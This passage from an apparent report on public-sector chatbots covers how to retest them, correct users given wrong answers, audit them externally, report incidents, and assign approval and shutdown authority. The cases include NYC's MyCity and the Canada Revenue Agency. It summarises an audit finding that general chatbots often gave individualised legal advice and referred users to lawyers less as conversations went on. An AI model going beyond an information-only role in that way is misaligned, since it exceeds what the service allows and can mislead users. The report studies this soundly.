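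According to the same ministerial answer, experts were still testing a second tool, which searches information about asylum seekers' home countries. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that this testing had stopped by August 2026. Country information changes quickly, so earlier test results are weak evidence about the quality of the tool's current answers.

### Changes that call for a new test

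Replacing a chatbot's model can invalidate earlier test results. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government*, the Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to allow upgrades to new models as they become available and treats these upgrades as part of running the service.

A higher overall score isn't enough to approve an upgrade, because the new model may get questions wrong that the old one got right. For example, if the old model got 450 of 500 test questions right and the new one got 460, the new model could have fixed 30 answers and broken 20. Experts should read those 20 first, since users who rely on the chatbot for those questions would start getting wrong answers. The team can also run the new model on recent questions from the log without showing users its answers.

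A chatbot needs a narrower test when new guidance is published. When the Canadian government published its budget on 4 November 2025, during the second trial, the AI Answers team added instructions about it within an hour. The team tested questions as soon as the budget pages appeared and adjusted which pages the chatbot used. It reports that the chatbot answered all the public's questions about the budget clearly and accurately. This approach works when the announcement date is known. For unannounced revisions, the publishing system could notify the chatbot team whenever an important page changes, and software could rerun every test question that depends on that page.

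New users can expose faults even if the software stays the same. At the station in Rio, spelling and grammar mistakes were extremely common. A different language can also expose faults. In early tests of AI Answers, French answers were more likely than English ones to be inaccurate and to contain invented web addresses. The team now has the model draft its answer in English and translate it into French, and by the second trial the scores in the two languages were almost identical.

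The evidence for other languages is more limited. Reviewers in the second trial marked 94 answers in 22 languages and found a similar spread of scores. That is about four answers per language, so the chatbot could perform badly in any one language without the reviewers noticing.

### Reaching people who received a wrong answer

Repairing a chatbot does not help people who have already acted on its mistakes. The AI Answers team reports repairs to the chatbot and to web pages, but no attempt to contact users who received faulty answers. If the reported error rates held for every question in the three trials, about 355 answers were faulty.

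Contacting those users would have been difficult. AI Answers blocks questions containing personal details such as names and phone numbers, so the team has little way of knowing who asked what. For example, the team could see in the log that the chatbot gave 40 people a wrong deadline, but not who those people were.

A service can contact some users even if they don't give the model their names. After answering a question on a high-risk topic, it could offer to email the user if it later finds a mistake. It would store the address separately from the conversation and delete it after the relevant deadline. Signed-in users could get a message in their account. The message shouldn't reveal the subject, because anyone who shares the user's inbox could learn, for example, that the user had asked about bankruptcy.

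AI Answers already displays an identification code with each conversation. A service could let anonymous users enter such a code later to see whether staff had corrected the answer. The service should also post a dated notice in the chatbot and on the linked page, explaining what was wrong, when the chatbot gave the wrong answer and what affected people should do now.

Under the UK GDPR, an organisation may keep users' contact details so that it can send them corrections, if it has a lawful basis, tells them why, collects only what it needs and deletes the details when it no longer needs them. The law does not require a service to identify anonymous users just to comply with it. A public body can therefore run an anonymous chatbot, but it can't fairly claim that privacy law prevents it from offering corrections.

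Services that store personal information also have a duty to let people correct it. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group warns that the Home Office may breach the UK GDPR if asylum applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. A saved chatbot conversation is personal data if it describes an identifiable user's income or illness, though a general answer about tax usually is not.

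Compensation should put people back where they would have been with the right answer. For a public body, that may mean accepting a late claim, cancelling a penalty or refunding a fee. Many users won't have saved the conversation, so the organisation should accept its own log as evidence that the chatbot was giving the wrong answer at the time. If 40 people filed late and each faces a C$100 penalty, cancelling the penalties costs C$4,000, and investigating each person's reasons could cost more.

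The organisation should first contact people who still have time to act, because a correction that arrives a week before the deadline may prevent any loss that would need compensation.

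## Errors found and reported from outside

An organisation can sample its own conversations every week and still miss a serious fault, or find one and leave the chatbot running. People outside the organisation usually can't see the logs, but they can type questions into a public chatbot and compare the answers with the law. In New York City, journalists tested a chatbot this way after the city had been offering it for months.

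### New York City's business chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams launched New York City's chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was meant to give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said the chatbot had earned people's trust. He also brought up the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

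The Markup, an American investigative newsroom, and its local partner, THE CITY, had tested the chatbot with questions a small business owner might ask, and they published the results on 29 March 2024. The chatbot told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and so is the third except in rare circumstances. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city passed the cash law in 2020, according to The Markup (2026), so a recent rule change can't explain that error.

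The reporters chose the questions, so nobody can work out from their articles how often the chatbot was wrong. But one confirmed answer telling employers to take workers' tips is enough to prove a dangerous fault. An employment lawyer with a short list of basic questions would probably have found it before the launch.

The following Tuesday, Adams acknowledged the problems and said the chatbot would stay online while staff fixed them. The city also replaced the page's warning that content might be "incorrect, harmful or biased" with one that described the chatbot as a beta product and told people not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. Reporters asked the chatbot that Tuesday whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it replied that they could.

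Readers found more errors after the story was published. A lawyer who represents tenants asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and the chatbot simply answered no. When the reporters entered the identical question twice, they got two very different answers, one with a disclaimer that the chatbot was not a lawyer. The Markup suspected that the city was changing the system, but chance variation could also explain the difference. An outsider cannot tell whether a better answer results from a repair or from chance.

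I would be wrong to treat the choice as all or nothing.

The city could have blocked questions about pay, tips and housing until lawyers had checked the answers, and still let the chatbot explain how to apply for a licence. A general warning did little for business owners who used the chatbot because they didn't know the law. The city later improved some answers, seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer, and made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

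The chatbot was still running when the mayor who launched it left office. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the journalists' reports and suggested cutting it to save money. By 4 February the chatbot was gone, just over 22 months after the first story. A notice on its page read "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. A list of the chatbot's wrong answers would have been more useful to an employer who had already started taking a share of workers' tips.

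### The Canadian audit

Auditors can get records that journalists can't. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, published by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada in October 2025, combined test calls with recordings of real calls and the agency's own reviews of its staff. Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls and asked up to five general questions in each. They also graded a sample of 153 recorded calls, 51 from each subject area.

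| | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' own questions: accurate | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Auditors' own questions: complete | 17% | 33% | 31% |
| Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, general questions: complete | 38% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account: accurate | 93% | 98% | 71% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account: complete | 86% | 90% | 61% |

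The well-known 17% is the lowest accuracy figure in the table. On general questions about individual tax, staff were accurate 50% of the time with real callers, about three times their rate with the auditors. That comparison is shaky because only about a fifth of calls concern general questions, so the sample may be small. The 50% accuracy and 38% completeness figures could come from as few as eight recorded calls, with four accurate answers and three complete ones. A sample that small would be compatible with a true accuracy rate from 22% to 78%.

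The auditors also put six questions, two from each area, to Charlie, the scripted chatbot that the agency has since replaced with a generative one. Charlie got two right, and its answers were brief and gave little context. Other publicly available AI tools, which the auditors don't name, got five right.

Six questions are too few to establish how accurate Charlie or the public tools were. The Wilson method gives a range of 10% to 70% for Charlie and 44% to 97% for the public tools, and the gap between them could be due to chance. Two questions per area are also too few to show which subjects Charlie handled badly. The result doesn't show that Charlie was more accurate than the phone line, because the phone line's 17% covers only individual tax and Charlie's questions covered all three areas.

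A small test is much better at refuting a claim of high accuracy than at supporting one. If Charlie had been 90% accurate on questions like these, it would have got two or fewer of the six right only about once in 800 such tests. Even a perfect six out of six would still have been compatible with an accuracy of about 61%. So the audit gave the agency good reason to doubt Charlie, but it was too small to justify trusting the public tools.

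### When internal reviewers miss the errors

The section on the agency's own reviewers may be the most useful part of the audit for anyone running a chatbot. The reviewers listened to more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25, up from almost 20,000 the year before. The auditors marked the calls from 51 of these reviews again.

| | Agency: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
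|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The percentages fit 31 calls about individual taxes and ten in each of the other areas. If so, the agency passed 45 of the 51 calls, while the auditors found only 34 complete. The reviewers' main weakness was therefore failing to notice omissions, which automated graders also struggle to detect. In one case, a reviewer marked a call as accurate after checking only one of the agent's answers, and the others were wrong.

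More reviewing also led to little correction. The agency spent over 130,000 hours on reviews, about an hour per call, which led to 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. Accuracy and completeness together counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, compared with 45% for the length of calls and keeping to the schedule. In one case, a reviewer identified wrong information, but the auditors found that nobody had corrected it with the caller. The agency accepted the auditors' recommendations.

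Journalists could not have found any of this by phoning the agency. An outside auditor of a chatbot should likewise ask for a sample of the answers that internal experts have passed, and mark them again without seeing the original marks.

### Independent tests of general-purpose chatbots

Many people ask ChatGPT, Gemini or another general-purpose chatbot the same questions that an organisation's own chatbot answers, so it is natural to compare them. Three recent tests of these general-purpose products used very different methods.

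| | Majithia and colleagues | Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* | Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7,355 per model, or 500 for ChatGPT models | 22, asked daily for ten weeks | 195 requests based on 65 court cases |
| Markers | A small language model | Staff of a fact-checking charity | A language model, with four lawyers reading 40 conversations |
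| Main result | Average scores from 0.75 to 0.87 | Mostly accurate, with recurring faults | 58.4% of responses gave legal advice |

The Open Data Institute's benchmark has 22,066 pairs of questions and answers, but each model answered only some of the questions. A language model wrote the pairs from 2,781 government web pages, imitating the way people ask for advice on online forums. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs. A smaller model split each chatbot's answer into separate claims and checked whether the reference answer supported them.

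The score combines precision with a measure of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. This measure can overstate how much of the reference an answer covers. If the reference has four facts and a chatbot makes four true claims that all elaborate on one of them, it gets full marks for recall despite leaving out the other three facts, any of which could be the condition that decides whether someone is eligible.

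The spread of scores is more informative than the averages. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81, because most of its answers scored very well and a minority scored very badly. In one bad answer, Llama 3.1 8B said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order. When models were given examples to follow, average scores fell for six models and rose for five, and the mean across all eleven dropped by only 0.003. These results hardly support the Open Data Institute's conclusion that examples made the models less accurate.

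In a benchmark by Full Fact, a British charity, people marked chatbots' answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Chatbots answered many of them reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes gave outdated figures as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute found the same kind of error when a model wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. Because the two tests used such different methods, the problem is probably real and common rather than a product of how either test was done.

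Repeating the same questions daily makes this a good test of consistency. But the roughly 1,500 answers each chatbot would give over ten weeks cover only 22 questions.

**The audit of legal advice.** In American law, people who aren't lawyers may explain the law in general but mostly may not apply it to someone's particular situation. Escher and colleagues collected 65 cases in which courts had ruled on this distinction, covering immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each case into a conversation with three requests, such as asking which documents to file or asking for help writing them. They ran every conversation on 23 models, three times with the user's location and three times without it, producing 26,910 responses.

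The 58.4% measures how often chatbots went beyond giving information. It is not an error rate, since even a correct answer counts if it applies the law to the user's case. That makes it relevant to services such as AVA that promise information only. The share ranged from 20.3% for one Llama model to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. The requests were written to draw out advice, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary conversations. A model sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of the two human markers less closely (kappa of about 0.6) than the markers' labels matched each other (0.78).

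Newer models gave legal advice more often, a trend unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they refer people to lawyers less often is weaker (p = 0.077). Referrals did clearly fall within a conversation, typically by 12.6 percentage points between the first and second replies, so a test of single questions would make a chatbot look more cautious than it is.

The lawyers' comments come closer to measuring harm. The lawyers found that chatbots failed to ask for essential facts, listed too few documents for an immigration application, and in one case suggested a threat that might count as extortion. But the four lawyers read only 40 conversations, based on a handful of cases, and nobody compared the advice with what people would do without help.

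Which? has also tested general-purpose chatbots on everyday consumer questions, and found that Copilot produced the false claim that passengers are always due a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. Which? gave ChatGPT the second-lowest score, although almost half of the AI users in its survey used it.

### Did they test the right product?

Suppliers often object that outsiders tested something the public doesn't use. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several models about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI replied that tests through its developer access don't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that when it later tried the same claims on its website, the answers consistently debunked them.

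The objection is partly fair, since a consumer product may add web search and safety filters. But Google's retest is inconclusive, because Full Fact had asked its questions just before publishing its own articles on the claims, and the chatbot could probably find those articles by the time Google tried the questions. Several models in the trial gave corrected answers once they could find the articles. Organisations that deploy chatbots also have less reason than consumers to dismiss such tests, because they usually rent models through the same developer access that the tests used.

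### What a useful incident report contains

An *incident* is an event in which a chatbot's answer caused harm or could plausibly have done so. Anyone can submit one to the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors review submissions and link them to news coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the news. Both depend heavily on journalism, so they are much more likely to include publicized errors, such as those made by New York's chatbot, than errors nobody notices.

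"The chatbot gave me wrong tax advice" is almost useless to the people who have to fix it. A good report includes:

- the exact question, any earlier messages in the conversation, and the full answer with its links
- the date, the product, and whether the person used an app, a website or developer access
- where the user lives, if the rules differ by place
- the correct answer, with a dated official source
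- how many times someone repeated the question and how often the error came back
- what the user did as a result, and what it cost them
- when the organisation heard about it and how it responded

Reporting how many times the question was asked would have helped in New York, where the chatbot gave several different answers about withholding rent. Whoever publishes the report should first remove personal details, especially in immigration or health cases. Near misses are worth reporting too, because the next user may not notice the error in time.

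### Why counts are not rates

A database can show that a kind of failure keeps happening, but not how often. Escher and colleagues cite a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, which held 2,199 cases in October 2026. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many court filings people had prepared with AI and how many false citations nobody caught. Full Fact's 39 errors have a similar limitation, and they came from questions about claims its reporters had picked for fact-checking.

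The number of reported errors also depends on how easy it is to complain. Suppose two chatbots each give 500 faulty answers. Users report 10% of them on the first, which has a prominent report button, but only 1% on the second, where the complaints form is hard to find. The second chatbot then looks ten times safer because it has five reports instead of 50.

Complaints may be about something other than the answers. Complaints about service at the Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres rose by 145% between 2021–22 and 2024–25. In 2024–25, the average wait to reach an agent doubled to 31 minutes, which could explain many of the complaints. An organisation that publishes its incidents should therefore also publish how many answers were given, how many of them experts checked, and any change in how users can report a fault.

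### Which incidents the law requires someone to report

The EU and two American states have passed laws that require reports of serious AI incidents. These laws mostly place the duty on the company that makes the model or system, not on the council or airline that offers a chatbot.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally 2 August 2026; in practice later |
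| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

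The EU deadlines are maximums, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also tell the provider and the authorities when it identifies one.

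Article 73 has little practical effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for those systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include deciding whether people qualify for public benefits and triaging emergency patients. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules is probably not covered, but one that tells individuals whether they qualify is more likely to be. Separate EU rules already require manufacturers of symptom checkers that count as medical devices to report serious incidents.

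The American thresholds are higher still. California's law covers events such as a death caused by a developer losing control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A patient's death after a chatbot told them to wait would probably not qualify on its own.

Most errors in this field fall far below these thresholds. For example, a wrong filing deadline leads to a C$100 penalty, a passenger doesn't claim a refund, or a carer never applies for an allowance. New York's answer about tips could have cost many workers money, yet neither American law would have required a report. Even thousands of small losses from the same wrong answer don't clearly add up to a serious incident under the EU definition.

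An organisation that wants to learn from such errors has to set a lower threshold of its own. It could publish every confirmed wrong answer that might have harmed a user's finances, rights or health, and the dates the chatbot gave it. Other bodies that answer the same questions could then test their own chatbots for the same mistake.

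## Who approves, owns and can withdraw the chatbot

Publishing a chatbot's errors helps users only if someone at the organisation has the authority to close a topic, order a repair or switch the chatbot off. New York's chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after journalists first published its illegal advice. Before the public starts using a chatbot, an organisation should decide who can approve, restrict and withdraw it, while nobody yet has a running service to defend.

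### One release decision from claim to renewal

Two government documents cover most of the steps. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) describes the UK's AI Testing Framework, which testers from across government wrote for public bodies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memo usually known as M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies. Suppose a tax agency drawing on both wants to release a chatbot for people who run small charities.

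| Step | Document | Who can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A page naming the version, the users, the topics and the product owner | The product owner |
| Impact assessment | An account of who could lose what, compared with existing help | Legal and privacy leads |
| Expert marking | Marked answers and a recommendation to release or not | Any expert who finds a dangerous answer |
| Independent review | Signed comments and a re-marked sample | The reviewer, who can send it back |
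| Decision | A signed approval with conditions and an end date | The senior owner |
| Later reviews | A dated renewal, pause or withdrawal | The manager on duty can pause; the senior owner can withdraw |

The right-hand column goes further than either document, because neither gives all these people a veto.

The product owner, who runs the chatbot from day to day, starts with a specific claim, in this case that this version tells people running small charities when and how to file and refers questions about penalties to staff.

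The impact assessment then sets out what could go wrong and for whom. Under M-25-21, it must cover the purpose and expected benefit, the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a timetable for reassessment. It must also include the independent reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. An agency may support the expected benefit with figures or with "qualitative analysis", so it could complete the assessment without an accuracy figure. A separate rule requires testing before release but sets no pass mark.

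Next, specialists in charity tax mark 900 of the chatbot's answers and pass 846, or 94%. The agency requires 90% for release, so the specialists recommend it. In the UK framework, the test report ends with one of three recommendations: proceed, proceed with conditions, or not ready.

The independent reviewer takes a random 100 of the 846 passed answers, marks them again without seeing the first marks, and fails six for leaving out a condition. If the specialists were right about the answers they failed, the chatbot's accuracy is about 88%, which is below the agency's criterion. This estimate is rough, since six failures in 100 are compatible with an accuracy from 82% to 91%, but the agency can no longer say that the chatbot has met the criterion. The review took only about eight hours.

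M-25-21 defines the independent reviewer as someone within the agency who had no part in development. That excludes the developers but not a colleague whose manager has promised a launch date. The reviewer's comments go to the person accepting the risk, who can approve the chatbot despite them. The review would be stronger if the reviewer reported to someone outside the product's chain of command, such as the head of internal audit, and the senior owner answered each objection in writing.

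The senior owner makes the decision. British government projects have a *senior responsible owner*, who is personally answerable for the result. DSIT's transparency record for GOV.UK Chat lists the Government Digital Service's Director of Products and Services in this role, and the chatbot's AI team is also part of Products and Services. Outsiders therefore know who is answerable, but a director whose own staff build the chatbot can't also check it independently.

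In the charity example, the senior owner could approve questions about filing dates and hold back the topics where the reviewer found missing conditions. The approval should also expire, say after six months or when the model changes, whichever comes first. The chatbot then goes offline unless someone produces new evidence, so stopping it doesn't depend on someone taking the unpleasant step of objecting to a colleague's running service. The UK framework recommends new tests and sign-off after significant changes, and suggests that the system "re-earn its safety badge" with each major update.

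### The power to stop

A team needs to test the off switch before launch. The UK framework recommends an emergency stop, a way to fall back on manual service, and a measure of how long a full shutdown takes. That measure starts when someone initiates the shutdown, so it excludes the time spent getting permission. An engineer who can switch off a chatbot in five minutes may first have to wait three days for approval from a director who is on leave.

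The manager on duty should be able to close a topic immediately, without asking anyone, because waiting for approval would leave users exposed to a known error. That is worse than the inconvenience of an unnecessary closure. Restarting the topic should require the senior owner's signature and the results of a new test. The plan also has to include an alternative with enough capacity for users while the topic is closed, so a phone line that is already full would not be adequate.

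Under M-25-21, agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and must stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risk. The memo does not define that level, so an agency that set no release criteria will have to argue during an incident about what level is appropriate.

### Which rules bind and which only advise

M-25-21 is binding on federal agencies, but its strictest rules cover only *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that decides who gets a benefit clearly qualifies, but a chatbot that explains the benefit may not, because the memo's list of presumed high-impact uses concerns decisions and actions by the agency, and the user is the one acting on the chatbot's answer. An agency could reasonably argue that its tax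 chatbot falls outside those stricter rules, even though a wrong answer could cost someone money.

The agency's Chief AI Officer can also exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration from the requirements, or waive individual requirements after a written risk assessment. The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary unless law or policy prevents it.

The UK framework is advice, so a department that skips the independent check breaks no rule in it. Boban describes the framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) presents it as a shared baseline for departments to adapt.

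Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), British public bodies publish a description of each tool, its purpose and its owner. Government policy, not an Act of Parliament, requires this of certain bodies for certain tools, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends it for the wider public sector. Bodies within the policy's scope must either publish a record or show how they plan to, according to the government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. *Document type*, a page of GOV.UK's technical documentation, shows that the site's search index held 155 such records by June 2026.

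The other two frameworks apply to any kind of organisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which groups its recommendations under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. They include written responsibilities, assessors who were not the system's front-line developers, and a way to deactivate a system that does not work as intended. As Mukundan and colleagues note, the framework also recommends demonstrating validity and reliability before deployment, but following it is voluntary. The White House told NIST to revise the framework in July 2025, but in October 2026 Mukundan and colleagues still relied on version 1.0, from 2023.

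ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews. An organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it meets these requirements. The standard is voluntary, though a customer can make certification a condition of a contract.

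| Framework | Status | What a completed record establishes |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Testing Framework | Advice | That a team tested the system and someone approved it |
| UK transparency record | Required by policy for some bodies and tools, recommended for others | What the tool is for and who is responsible |
| M-25-21 | Binding on US agencies for high-impact AI | That the agency reports having taken each required step |
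| NIST framework | Voluntary | That the organisation says it followed the recommendations |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | That an auditor found the management system in place |

None of these records shows how often a chatbot is right. An organisation could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, publish a transparency record and complete every M-25-21 form for a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, provided it documented the risk and someone accepted it. The documents are still useful because they name an owner, whom an outsider can ask for the test results. A buyer who sees a certificate should also ask for the marked answers.

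### What happened when US agencies had to comply

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered nor published an updated inventory. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the nine compliance fields for 90 uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The rules evidently led some agencies to withdraw systems, which voluntary guidance seldom does.

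Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools. These decisions may have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the basis for a decision about someone's rights. But agencies decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact, which gives them an incentive to avoid the label and the extra work it requires.

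A general statement of compliance is weak evidence, as NASA's case shows. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory recorded that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review.

Even complete entries would contain little information about errors, because a field can record that an agency tested a system without giving the score. More detailed documents may exist, but the public can't always read them. FedScoop reports that the Department of Labor keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository".

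### What to obtain from the supplier

A deploying organisation can't keep its promises to users if the supplier can change the model without notice. The contract should therefore give the organisation test results for the chatbot's actual use, notice of model changes and incidents, access to logs, and the right to audit.

The most detailed recent model is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots that handle government data and overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) details the testing and access rights.

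| What to obtain | What the GSA clause provides |
|---|---|
| Test results for the actual use | The agency can run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users |
| Notice of model changes | Notice within seven days of identifying a harmful change, and "reasonable efforts" to give 30 days' access to a major new version, or 15 to a minor one, before the old one goes |
| Access to logs | A summary of retrieved sources, model choices and intermediate steps, where the system records them |
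| Notice of incidents | Notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause |
| Right to audit | Automated assessments of truthfulness, safety and bias |

The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so users may already have been getting worse answers for some time. In a service as busy as the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, they would receive almost 69,000 more answers in that week. A better contract for a chatbot with consequential answers would require the supplier to give notice before any planned change and within a day of discovering a harmful one.

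Thirty days is enough for a repeat test if the organisation has its questions and markers ready. Marking 2,995 answers takes about 250 hours, which two full-time experts could finish in 30 days, or three in 15. A new trial with members of the public would be hard to fit into either period, so an organisation that relies on such a trial may have to stay on the old model for longer or narrow the service.

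The supplier may not control when the chatbot's model is retired. OpenAI can retire the model behind Alaska's AVA without asking the courts or LawDroid. If it does, the GSA clause only requires the contractor to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access to the replacement. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, giving developers 61 days. OpenAI had scheduled its own testing tool to shut down on the same date, so a team that relied on that tool would have had to replace it as well. Organisations should store their test questions and marking rules where no supplier can cut off access to them.

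They should also keep most of the questions secret. M-25-21 advises agencies to make sure suppliers don't train their systems on the test data.

The clause is weakest on incidents. A supplier that hands over data improperly would have to report it, but a chatbot that gives a wrong tax deadline doesn't obviously violate anything in the clause. The contract should therefore use the deploying organisation's own, lower threshold for what counts as an incident. It should also cover faults the supplier learns about from other customers, who may report a fault long before the organisation encounters it.

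Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause lets the government suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the performance problems. But after a termination for cause, the contractor has to pay no more than 25% of the affected order's value towards decommissioning. An agency that removes a faulty chatbot may therefore have to pay some of the cost itself, and should budget for this before signing.

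Contractors also won some concessions. The law firm PilieroMazza described the draft's rule on access to new models as far less burdensome than the previous version. A county court has much less bargaining power than the GSA and may get even weaker terms. If a supplier refuses to give notice of changes, the court can run a short set of test questions every day to detect them, though it will learn of a change only after users have encountered it.

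### Why review fails

The evidence on why reviews fail consists of case reports, so it can show how a review goes wrong but not how often.

Rewards for speed or savings are one cause. The Canadian tax agency's call centres assessed staff far more on call times and schedules than on correct answers. M-25-21 creates a similar conflict by making the Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting the adoption of AI, overseeing its risks and deciding on waivers. An officer judged by the number of systems launched has a reason to grant a waiver. An organisation can reduce this pressure by judging the product owner partly on confirmed severe errors, and by having someone with no launch targets decide on waivers.

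Budget cuts can also remove the people who check the chatbot's answers. A technology official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An approval that depends on human checks should therefore state how many hours they need. Marking 100 answers a week takes about eight hours, and if nobody has that time, the approval should lapse. According to the UK framework, staff who rely on AI may also gradually lose the skills they need to check it.

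Unclear ownership is easy to miss because every part of the system has somebody in charge. Suppose the charity chatbot gives an outdated deadline. The policy team owns the page, the developers own the search program, and the supplier owns the model, so each can plausibly blame another. The product owner therefore has to be accountable for the chatbot's answer, whichever part caused the error, and must be able to make the others fix their parts.

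In September 2026 the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration found that the agency had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency's public inventory omitted the pilot. The inspector general believed it was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. Without a working board, the agency had no obvious place to settle the dispute. It has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. The pilot was an internal tool, not a public chatbot, but a disagreement over whether a benefits chatbot is high-impact could stall in the same way.

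An honest, competent review can also be ignored. If reviewers can only comment, a senior owner under pressure to launch can do so despite their objections. The validity case that Mukundan and colleagues propose is stricter because each finding has a consequence, such as suspending the affected use. Organisations should write down such consequences before the review, when nobody knows whom they will inconvenience.

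### Whether any of this reduces errors

No published study appears to measure whether impact assessments, independent review or named owners reduce a chatbot's errors or the harm they cause. The argument for these practices is based on individual cases and on the reasonable belief that people take more care when they are responsible for the result.

The British government has come closest to evaluating one of them. In 2025, the Government Digital Service planned to check whether existing records were achieving their original purpose (*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*). In March 2026, it analysed how well the records increase public understanding and trust (*Working in the open*). Those aims are worthwhile, but trust can rise while accuracy stays the same. If a chatbot is wrong one time in ten, more trust could even mean that fewer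 people check its answers.

The Canadian audit indirectly supports independent review. The auditors found many incomplete calls that the tax agency's own reviewers had passed. This suggests that outsiders notice more problems, but it is not evidence that callers later got better answers.

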